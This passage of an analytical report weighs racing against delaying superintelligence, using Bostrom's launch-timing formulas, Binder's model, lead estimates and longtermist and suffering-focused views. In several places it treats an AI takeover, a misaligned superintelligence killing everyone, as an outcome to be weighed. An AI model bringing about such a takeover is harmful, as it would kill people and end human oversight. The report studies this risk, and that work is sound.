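If the threat of sabotage works, it slows the race, because a government gains little from rushing towards a monopoly that its rivals will not let it reach. But sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see. A government may start a war over a commercial product if it acts too early, and it loses its chance if it waits too long. A faster explosion leaves less time in which to avoid both mistakes.

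Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to reduce the danger by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. A country that expects sabotage may prefer to hide its data centres instead. The threat of sabotage also does little about competition between companies in the same country, since their own government is unlikely to bomb them.

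### When the winner's identity does not matter

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that the right people should build superintelligence first. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website of their 2025 book, they argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, and that humanity cannot rely on the usual trial and error. They contrast AI developers, who have no safety manual, with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected theirs but ran a reactor that scientists understood. They write that "the AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," so a well-meaning winner would fare no better than a bad one.

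This is right if the risk is close to 100% whichever project wins. Suppose the careful project would cause a catastrophe 97% of the time and the careless one 99%. Raising the careful project's chance of winning from 50% to 80% only lowers the total risk from 98% to 97.4%, even if hurrying adds no risk of its own. With the 10% and 40% risks from the earlier example, the same change would lower the total from 25% to 16%.

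If the risk were 30% for both projects, the winner's identity would make no difference to the chance of catastrophe, but it would still decide who held power in the other 70% of cases. Aschenbrenner's fear of a permanent dictatorship would then matter a great deal. The argument could also stop applying if someone found an alignment method that worked but took an extra year to use, because the risk could then depend on whether the winner was careful enough to take the year.

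In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that AI researchers find it easy to imagine a rival beating them and hard to imagine their own mistake killing everyone. He had once argued for going ahead at full speed himself, until he saw that even the best of the competing projects could still destroy the world. One commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendly AI before designing an AI would miss important things and would probably not be first. Another reader replied that there is no point in reaching a destination faster unless you know it is a good one.

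Legg's objection has held up well in one respect, since much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working models. A careful project therefore has a reason to stay near the frontier, where it can study the latest systems, but it can do so without being first to launch a superintelligence.

### How much lead there is to spend

A project that stops to work on safety loses a month of its lead every month if its rival keeps going at the same speed. It can instead slow down. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and moves a third of its people and chips to safety, so that its capability work goes at two-thirds speed. It then loses a third of a month of lead each month and stays ahead for two years. It puts as much effort into safety as if it had stopped for eight months, but has two years to do the work that has to happen in sequence. However, it also makes 16 months of progress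 on capability, which might be enough to reach the dangerous system before the safety work is finished.

How long a company can slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead over its closest rival, which for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is usually another American company. Outsiders cannot measure these leads precisely, because companies keep some of their strongest models to themselves, but each of the three has released strong new models this autumn, and a public lead seems to last weeks or a few months. None of them can count on having enough time for Aschenbrenner's six-month pause. They can use the American lead over China to slow down only if they do so together, by agreement or because their government makes them.

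Estimates of that national lead vary. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla estimate of four months for Chinese models that anyone can download. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 27 November 2026) reported that China could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A six-month American pause would give China the lead if the gap is four months, but would leave the United States three months ahead if it is nine.

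Other estimates measure the gap in performance instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. The gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting a small gap. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay. If the best models took eight months to go from 94% to 97% on a test, a rival still at 94% is eight months behind.

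Model scores don't reflect how many chips a country has, which will matter more as AI does more of the research. A country with an equally good model but a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many automated researchers, so a small gap could widen quickly during an intelligence explosion. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Dario Amodei as writing that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit, and China has the advantage there. It had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

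None of these figures shows how long the lead would last if American companies slowed down. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, data and talent from what they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Suppose China is six months behind and half of its progress comes from American sources, which it would lose if American progress stopped. China would move at half speed during an American pause and take a year to catch up. If nearly all of its progress were its own, it would take about six months. tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention because it probably contributes a lot and may be comparatively easy to stop.

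## The verdict if only people now alive count

Binder's model leaves out ordinary deaths, because humanity survives them. But about 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing. On the person-affecting view, those deaths are the main harm of waiting. Bostrom takes this view in his 2026 paper and works out how much AI risk people alive today should accept for a chance of much longer lives.

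### Launching now or never

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will hold everyone's annual chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

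If the launch kills everyone with probability x, launching gives a life expectancy of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because a successful launch would multiply people's remaining years by 35. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved hard to stop, people would have 60 years left instead of 40. Launching would then raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one third. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the 60 years would count as 120 and the threshold would rise to two thirds.

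The risk here is the chance that everyone dies, not the chance that the AI is misaligned. Bostrom thinks a misaligned superintelligence might leave people alive, in which case they could accept an even higher chance of misalignment. But a LessWrong commenter pointed out that survival could be worse than death, for example if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, a 25% chance of giving people 1,400 good years, and a 25% chance of giving them 1,400 equally bad years. The last two outcomes cancel out, so people would do better never to launch, even though the chance of extinction is far below 97%.

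Another commenter objected to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the model, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give each of the others 1,400 years of life would therefore be as acceptable as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter expected nearly everyone to find that outcome horrible.

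Bostrom replied that the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the years are distributed among people and whether they value later years as much as earlier ones. He added that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the measurable results are the same. These are good reasons to judge the two deals differently, but they are also reasons not to decide by life expectancy alone. The commenter answered that launching at a high risk can also be the best plan in the more elaborate models. For example, if AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best plan in the next model is to launch when the risk is still 32%.

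### The best date to launch

Safety work can lower the risk before a launch, so Bostrom's second model asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after it. He sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400, or 2.5% and 0.07%. AI risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. If the launch comes after t years, the life expectancy of someone alive today is

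E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first part is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person lives to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow a success.

Take the earlier example again, in which AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year (r is about 0.105). At first, waiting gains each person about 74 expected years for every year waited, because the launch becomes safer (0.105 × 0.5 × 1,400), plus the one year of ordinary life. It loses 17.5 years, because some people die before the launch (0.025 × 0.5 × 1,400). As in Binder's model, people should launch when the two are equal. Here that happens when AI risk is down to about 19%, and both are about 28.5 years. In general, they should launch when AI risk reaches

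p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

This takes about 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50% and about eight months from 20%. If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives the 97% threshold again.

Binder's formula is nearly the same, but it uses the yearly chance that humanity is destroyed instead of the yearly chance that a person dies. With the same safety progress and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best plan under Binder's rule is to wait 38 years and launch at a risk of 0.9%. By then, 61% of the people in Bostrom's model would be dead. Today's population would have a life expectancy of about 560 years under that plan, compared with 700 for an immediate launch and 910 for a launch after 9.4 years. An immediate launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone is therefore better for people now alive than the wait that gives humanity its best chance of survival.

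The best date depends on how fast safety work goes:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
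| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

If safety work goes very fast, people soon have a system that is safe enough. If it goes very slowly, many of them die before it achieves much. The longest waits come in between, and only when the starting risk is high. (The published table has 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but the formula gives 31.4.)

One commenter called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and thought that a million years would favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. That is right if safety work is making no progress. If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the length of the prize makes little difference once it is large:

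| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Launching now beats never if risk is below | Best wait | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 19.5 years | 6% |
| 120 years | 67% | 12.9 years | 13% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 1 million years | 99.996% | 9.1 years | 19% |

People who stand to gain a million years of life lose more by dying before the launch, but they also lose more if the launch fails. The best launch date then depends almost entirely on which of these two outcomes is more likely.

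The yearly death rate matters much more. The model assumes a 2.5% chance of dying each year at every age. That implies an average of 40 remaining years, which is reasonable, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next two decades. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only about 0.76% of the world's population, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.76%, the formula gives a best wait of 20 years and a launch risk of 6%. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so on the model's other assumptions the best wait is between 9.4 and 20 years, and probably closer to 20.

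Another commenter worried that people who followed the model would never launch, since each year they would find that those then alive should wait a few more years. The formula doesn't have this problem, because it compares the current AI risk with a fixed threshold, and the risk gets closer to that threshold every year. With realistic ages, though, the launch date could move somewhat later, because children born during the wait would join the people who count, and they would lose the least by waiting longer.

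The paper also has phased models, in which safety work speeds up once a finished system exists. In these models, a short pause at that stage is often best.

### Impatience and a better life

People may care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future at 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about 33 years of life today, less than twice the value of the 40 years they already expect, which are worth about 18. In a choice between now and never, the highest AI risk they should accept then falls from 97% to 44%.

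Discounting also makes them wait longer if they can choose the date. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting raises the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect is much larger when safety work is slow. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people who don't discount should launch immediately, while those who discount at 3% should wait 29 years.

Superintelligence might also make life better. Let q be how many times as good life would be after the launch, and ρ the discount rate. People should then launch when AI risk reaches

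p = (m₀ + ρ − (m₁ + ρ)/q)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Without discounting, better lives hardly change the date, because 1,400 years already outweigh everything else. With discounting, they bring it forward, and they can reverse the effect of impatience. These are the best waits from a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year:

| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Life after launch twice as good |
|---|---|---|
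| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Impatient people care less about centuries of extra life, which is a reason to protect the years they have now. But if life will improve, they also want the improvement soon. In this example, the second reason outweighs the first once life after the launch is more than about 23% better than life today.

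In this case, no improvement in life after the launch is large enough to justify launching at once. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who discount at 3% should wait about 3.6 years, until the risk is 34%. A better life after the launch also means they lose more if a hasty launch kills them.

### Diminishing returns to a long life

So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as much as 35 lives of 40 years. Bostrom doubts that people value life this way, since few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore makes the value of a life proportional to x^(1−γ), where x is its length adjusted for discounting and quality. The larger γ is, the less each additional year adds.

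Studies in health economics suggest values of γ between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he mostly uses 0.26. Someone with that value would accept the gamble only if the chance of doubling were at least 60%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, this value lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the starting risk is 50%, and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. When the starting risk is 20%, people should wait about 13 months instead of launching immediately.

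The change is modest partly because discounting has already reduced the gain to the equivalent of about 65 good years at today's standard. We also can't learn much from studies of ordinary lifespans about how people would value their nine-hundredth year. Someone who saw little point in living beyond 100 would be closer to the case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years.

Diminishing returns matter greatly in an earlier model, from the economist Charles Jones's paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same chance of causing extinction every year. AI is therefore a state risk in Jones's model, whereas in Bostrom's model people face the AI risk once, and it falls while they wait.

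Jones found that the best running time is highly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This is because richer people put more value on staying alive relative to buying more, an effect that Jones and Robert Hall described in 2007 and Aschenbrenner later built into his growth model. A rich society therefore gains little from further growth compared with what it would lose in an extinction. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

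This is a reason to be careful with the quality-of-life figures in Bostrom's simplest model. In that model, if life became ten times as good, launching would be worthwhile at any risk below 90%, even if nobody lived longer. But if extra consumption improves life less and less as people get richer, wealth alone is unlikely to make life ten times as good for people who are already comfortable. Someone who expects superintelligence to make everyone rich but doubts that it can stop ageing should accept a much lower risk than 97%.

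Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model to include economic growth from sources other than AI and safety progress from pausing or investing in safety. The second addition brings the model closer to Bostrom's, in which delay is useful mainly because it makes AI safer.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The average of 40 remaining years hides large differences between people. By the same formula, with AI risk at 50% and falling by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, and someone with 5 years left should want one immediately. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, and so loses almost nothing by waiting until ageing starts to raise that rate.

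Prioritarianism, the view that the interests of worse-off people deserve extra weight, would probably bring the best launch date forward. Bostrom argues that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, while the old and the sick are less able to wait for better odds. He also thinks people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, because their much lower life expectancy outweighs the fact that their populations are younger.

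The effect on the best date depends on what makes someone worse off. If it is having few years left, the old get more weight and the best date is earlier. If it is having lived only a few years so far, the young get more weight and the best date is later. Bostrom rejects the second idea by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, when there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less.

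He thinks comparing people's total lifespans is more plausible. In rich countries, this comparison also favours an earlier launch, because children can expect decades of medical progress and so will probably live longer than most of today's adults. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the effect unclear.

The date would move much later if about seventy years made a full life and further years added little. The old would already have had a full life, and a failed launch would deprive the young of one. Bostrom thinks people find this idea attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might prevent. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

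His case for an earlier date ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. Ranking them by how their lives actually turn out could support a later date, because a five-year-old killed by a failed launch has a shorter life than almost anyone who dies of old age during a delay.

The case also assumes that poor people would receive the new treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching now would still raise the average at any risk below 77%. But if the other nine in ten gained nothing else from the launch, any risk would leave them worse off.

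### If people expect long lives anyway

Long before this paper, Katja Grace noticed that the person-affecting case for speed depends on people's lives being short. In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace agreed that the person-affecting view probably favours speeding up many technologies at present. But Grace argued that people now alive should fear catastrophe again once other technologies have a reasonable chance of greatly extending their lives.

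Suppose people have a one-in-five chance of living another 1,400 years without superintelligence, and otherwise live another 40. Their remaining life expectancy is then 312 years. If the choice is between superintelligence now and never, the highest risk they should accept falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance of living that long without superintelligence is one in two, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%.

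Bostrom accepts the point and gives an example. If people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they might prefer to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because those 50 years would carry no more risk of death than about 10 years do now. They could start planning for the longer wait as soon as they saw the breakthrough coming.

A commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also thought there was a decent chance that existing methods of cryonics work well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. Cryonics preserves people after death in the hope of reviving them later. He gave no overall probability of a breakthrough, and the dates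 in his main tables apply only if that probability is low.

### Consent and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines asking ordinary people how much they would value living to 1,000, and what chance of everyone being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return. He expects most of them to refuse even 1% and to find the question absurd. Even if they misunderstand their own interests, he does not think that justifies gambling with their lives. He has no survey to support his guess about their answers, but if it is right, either most people don't much want to live to 1,000, or they care about things the model leaves out.

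Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested several such things in a comment on the LessWrong version. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for parents favours an earlier one. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He said the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he had set aside.

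But people now alive want humanity to survive, so a full account of their interests ought to include that wish. How much it matters depends on how strongly they feel it. Suppose someone cares about humanity's survival as much as about 1,000 extra years of their own life, and thinks humanity will survive if nobody launches. At a risk of x, launching now is worth (1 − x) × 2,400 years and never launching is worth 1,040 years, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 57%.

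Commenters disagreed about how strong this concern is. One argued that it is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another thought that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive went on to lead a happy life.

Häggström also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He suspects Bostrom will defend himself by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström wants him to take responsibility for choosing to publish that analysis first.

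Bostrom made a similar point to Kulveit, who had complained that the model puts a utilitarian planner in charge of the patient's operation. Bostrom would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Similarly, one can work out how a launch would affect different interests without settling who ought to decide. He expected the actual decision to come from a far from ideal process, and hoped to help people see which way to nudge it.

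That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. A launch would also endanger people who refused the risk. But some people who never consented to a delay would die waiting for treatments they would gladly have taken the risk to get. Whether launching and delaying are morally equal in this respect depends partly on whether holding back a cure counts as harming the patient or only as failing to help. One LessWrong commenter said that a government that forcibly delayed a cure would be harming the people who died without it, and another said that the disease would be to blame.

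Häggström's majority might choose a later date than the optimal one in Bostrom's model, even if everyone voted purely out of self-interest. The model maximises average life expectancy, so each old or sick person who dies just before a successful launch counts as a loss of 1,400 years, but in a vote that person would have only one vote. About half the world's population is under 31, and most of them won't face an annual risk of death near 2.5% for decades.

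## The verdict if future people and other values count

Most of the people whose existence may depend on a launch have not been born, so they cannot vote on it. If civilisation survives, people could go on being born for millions of years. On the impersonal view, extinction is therefore far worse than eight billion early deaths.

### The lives lost by waiting

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that advanced technology could use the resources around one star to run 10⁴² calculations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Computers around all those stars could therefore run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lived for about a century, each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. He also estimated that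 if an average star instead supported ten billion biological humans, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom told utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though the argument above looks like an overwhelming case for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of the time in which people could live in them, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the settled galaxies could support life for a billion years, 1% of that time is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

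The argument assumes that the good in different lives adds up, and that a life counts for about as much regardless of when someone lives it. The conclusion has also changed what people mean by the paper's title, "Astronomical Waste". Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from settling space late, but according to the EA Forum's entry on the term, writers now usually mean the loss from never settling it.

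The paper also anticipated Bostrom's later argument for speed. People now alive gain little from settled galaxies unless they live to see them, and he thought it would be overconfident to give the necessary breakthroughs less than about a 1% chance of coming in time.

### The same facts, opposite verdicts

Here is an example invented for this report. On the fast path, people launch superintelligence now, with a 30% risk that it kills everyone. On the slow path, they launch it in ten years, after safety work has halved the risk to 15%. During the wait, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which includes a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. If the launch succeeds, people live another 1,400 years on average, as in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

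On the fast path, people now alive can expect 0.70 × 1,400, or 980 years. On the slow path, 77.9% of them live to see the launch, which succeeds 85% of the time, so they can expect 0.779 × 0.85 × 1,400, or about 927 years, plus nearly nine years of life before the launch.

Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* maximises civilisation's chance of long-run survival. That chance is 70% on the fast path and 84% on the slow path. The slow-path figure combines a 99% chance of getting through the ten years with an 85% chance of a successful launch.

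| | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Now | In ten years |
| AI risk at launch | 30% | 15% |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 980 years | 936 years |
| Chance of long-run survival | 70% | 84% |

Someone who counts only people now alive should choose the fast path, and someone who also counts future generations should choose the slow one, even if they agree about every number in the table. But the disagreement has limits. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

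| Number changed | Both favour speed | They disagree | Both favour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk on the fast path | Below 16% | 16% to 33% | Above 33% |
| Length of the delay | Above 194 years | 8 to 194 years | Below 8 years |
| Background hazard per year | Above 1.9% | Below 1.9% | Never |
| Yearly death rate | Never | Above 2% | Below 2% |

If launching now carried a 10% risk, waiting ten years to launch at a 15% risk would be foolish. If launching now carried a 40% risk, waiting would reduce the risk enough that even people who might die during the wait should accept it. The answer depends on values only when the risk of launching now is between about 16% and 33%.

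A background hazard of about 2% a year also ends the disagreement. Civilisation would then have only an 82% chance of surviving the ten-year wait, and its overall chance of survival would fall to 70%, no better than on the fast path. People now alive already preferred the fast path, and a more dangerous wait wouldn't change that.

In the row on the length of the delay, waiting is assumed to cut the risk from 30% to 15%, however long it takes. People now alive would accept a wait of about 8 years for that cut. On the impersonal view, if the only harm from waiting were the lives that never began, and the future could last a billion years, the same cut would justify a delay of 176 million years. Including the 0.1% hazard shortens this to 194 years. For future generations, then, the main harm from waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first.

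The death rate matters most in practice, because the real rate, about 0.76% a year, is well below the threshold. At that rate, people now alive could expect about 1,110 years on the slow path, so they too should prefer it. The two standards would then disagree only if the fast path's risk were between about 16% and 21%. A ten-year delay therefore causes less disagreement than the example suggests, although the standards would still disagree about a thirty-year delay.

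### Whether haste also brings the end closer

Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by waiting assumes that the end of civilisation has a fixed date. If the stars burn out on schedule, settling the galaxy a year sooner adds a year of settled life. Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, gives formulas for his point that the benefit of faster progress depends on whether the end moves too. Let v₀ be the value of a year at today's standard and v₁ the value of a year at the end of civilisation. If all progress happens t years sooner and the end date stays the same, the gain is about

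(v₁ − v₀) × t,

because people skip t years like today's and get t more years like the last ones. If the end also comes t years sooner, they simply lose v₀ × t.

An asteroid or a dying sun would end humanity on a fixed date, but decadence, exhausted resources and war with new weapons may all come sooner if progress does. If the last years are a thousand times as good as today's, moving progress forward by one year gains the equivalent of 999 present-day years when the end date is fixed, but loses one when the end also comes a year sooner. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord complains that people who study the benefits of progress hardly ever ask which kind of end to expect. He doesn't try to settle the question, and he stresses that he is not calling progress bad.

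Faster progress would bring forward an end to humanity caused by a misaligned superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence might prevent every end that humanity could bring on itself, leaving only those whose dates don't depend on the pace of progress. Reaching it a year sooner would then be a real but small gain. The gain from moving progress forward does not depend on how long the future lasts, whereas a cut in existential risk is worth more the longer the future is. If the future lasts a billion years at its final standard, moving everything forward by a year is worth about as much as cutting existential risk by one part in a billion.

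Making all later progress permanently faster would matter much more. If progress were 1% faster and humanity's end came correspondingly sooner, humanity would lose about 1% of the future's total value. But Ord suspects that a permanent speed-up would usually have happened anyway, so whoever causes it only makes it happen earlier. Likewise, if several projects are close to building superintelligence, the one that builds it first may only make it arrive earlier.

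Impatience could also change an impersonal verdict in favour of speed. In the example, someone who discounts the good of future generations by more than about 1.8% a year should choose the fast path, because discounting over ten years removes more value than the better chance of survival adds. Ord rejects this kind of discounting. He cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, even if they want their own treats early.

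### How good the surviving futures are

The survival figures treat all surviving futures as equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against this assumption, and against Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In one example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but only by setting up a strong world government whose authoritarian control makes the whole future 5% worse. Under Bostrom's rule, they should set it up, even though doing so lowers the future's value, on average, from 99% to 95% of its full value.

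In the fast-or-slow example, the slow path stops being better if its surviving futures are more than about 17% worse than the fast path's. That could happen if a ten-year delay required a global police power that never gave up its authority. But delay could also make the surviving futures better. Forethought expects that people may soon make nearly irreversible decisions about the rights of digital minds, the ownership of other star systems and who controls advanced AI. It lists postponing AI as one way to get more time to think about these decisions.

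Bostrom's rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. He has suggested that good enough civilisations might gradually find the best path. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid learning it. Another defence of the rule is that value has an upper limit, so a happy society of a hundred billion people would already be nearly as good as any future could be. Forethought shares this intuition but does not think it justifies ignoring everything except survival.

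In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) thinks that people who prioritize the distant future now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction, perhaps partly because alignment looks more promising than it did.

### If preventing suffering comes first

Some people think a future full of misery would be worse than extinction. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. Some people prioritize these risks because they think no amount of happiness can make up for torture. Others do so because they think helping people who exist matters more than creating extra happy ones.

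If humanity filled the galaxy with people, 99% of them happy and 1% suffering terribly, a classical utilitarian might welcome that future because the happiness would far exceed the suffering. *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, an essay last updated in 2021, counts it as a realised s-risk, because 1% of such a population is still an enormous number of people. A nearly ideal future is, by the essay's guess, about 40 times less likely than one in which humanity settles space with much less happiness. The essay concludes that preventing extinction is unlikely to be a good use of effort for people who mainly want to prevent suffering, but that aligning AI probably is.

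In the example, the slow path lowers the chance of a future run by misaligned AI from 30% to about 15% and raises the chance of one run by aligned AI from 70% to 84%. The remaining 1% is the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to suffer. The slow path therefore produces less expected suffering only if a future run by misaligned AI would contain more than about 93% as much suffering as one run by aligned AI.

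People who have thought hard about this comparison disagree widely. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 52% chance that human control of advanced AI would mean less suffering than no human control. Pablo Stafforini, who answered many of the same questions, gives 5% in *My beliefs, updated*. His reason, given in *My beliefs*, is that an uncontrolled AI would probably create no suffering at all. Tomasik's 52% hardly favours either path, and he calls most of his figures quick guesses.

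Even if Stafforini is right that an uncontrolled AI would cause no suffering, the slow path could be better if the extra years reduced the suffering in aligned futures. In the example, the reduction would have to be at least 17%. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) gives reasons to expect some improvement. Developers in a hurry are less likely to add safeguards against AI systems that run scientific simulations containing conscious beings, or that have parts that suffer. They also have less time to reach compromises with people whose values differ from theirs. In the essay's thought experiment, medieval people race to the verge of advanced AI. Their institutions improve quickly too, but they lack centuries of learning about how to live together. The essay also gives the main counterargument, that conditions today are fairly good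 and could get worse during a delay.

*Thoughts on AI pause* says that a future controlled by AI could be horrific, but so could one controlled by humans, and doubts that any realistic pause would clearly help. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* warns that even successful alignment research may make misuse more likely, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner would do so even if the owner were cruel. People who prioritize reducing suffering therefore have better reason to support particular safeguards than to take a side on timing.

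### If AI successors count

Calling an AI takeover an existential catastrophe assumes that the future would then be nearly worthless. Some utilitarians who oppose delay reject this assumption. Unlike an asteroid, an AI that killed everyone might go on to build a civilisation of minds that think and feel. Every human generation already dies and leaves the world to others, and if these minds' happiness counts as much as ours, it would be speciesist to write off their future just because they are not human.

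Suppose a future run by misaligned AI is worth a fraction w of an aligned one. The fast path is then worth 0.70 + 0.30w and the slow path about 0.84 + 0.15w. The slow path is better unless w is above about 93%, so AI civilisations would have to be worth almost as much as our own to reverse the verdict. If w is one half, the slow path is worth 92% of the ideal and the fast path 85%.

If w is 100%, the fast path is worth 100% and the slow path 99%, so the impersonal case for delay disappears. The interests of people alive today could then decide the question, though at realistic death rates even those people would prefer the slow path in this example.

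Nobody can estimate w with any confidence. The AI systems might not be conscious. They might be conscious but want things that nobody would consider worth having, or they might create more happiness than humans would. Uncertainty about AI's values doesn't make w equal to 100%, though people who argue for treating the systems as equal successors say the uncertainty runs in both directions, so there is no reason to assume the human future is better. If every value of w from 0 to 100% were equally likely, the average would be 50%, and delay would be better. An average above 93% requires a fair chance that AI would make a better future than people would.

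The comparison with human generations also leaves out how the takeover happens. Parents usually die of old age, after choosing to have children, whereas a misaligned AI might kill eight billion people who wanted to live. Even someone who considers AI minds worthy successors could object to that and hope that people and AI share the future instead.

### Whether future people can be left out

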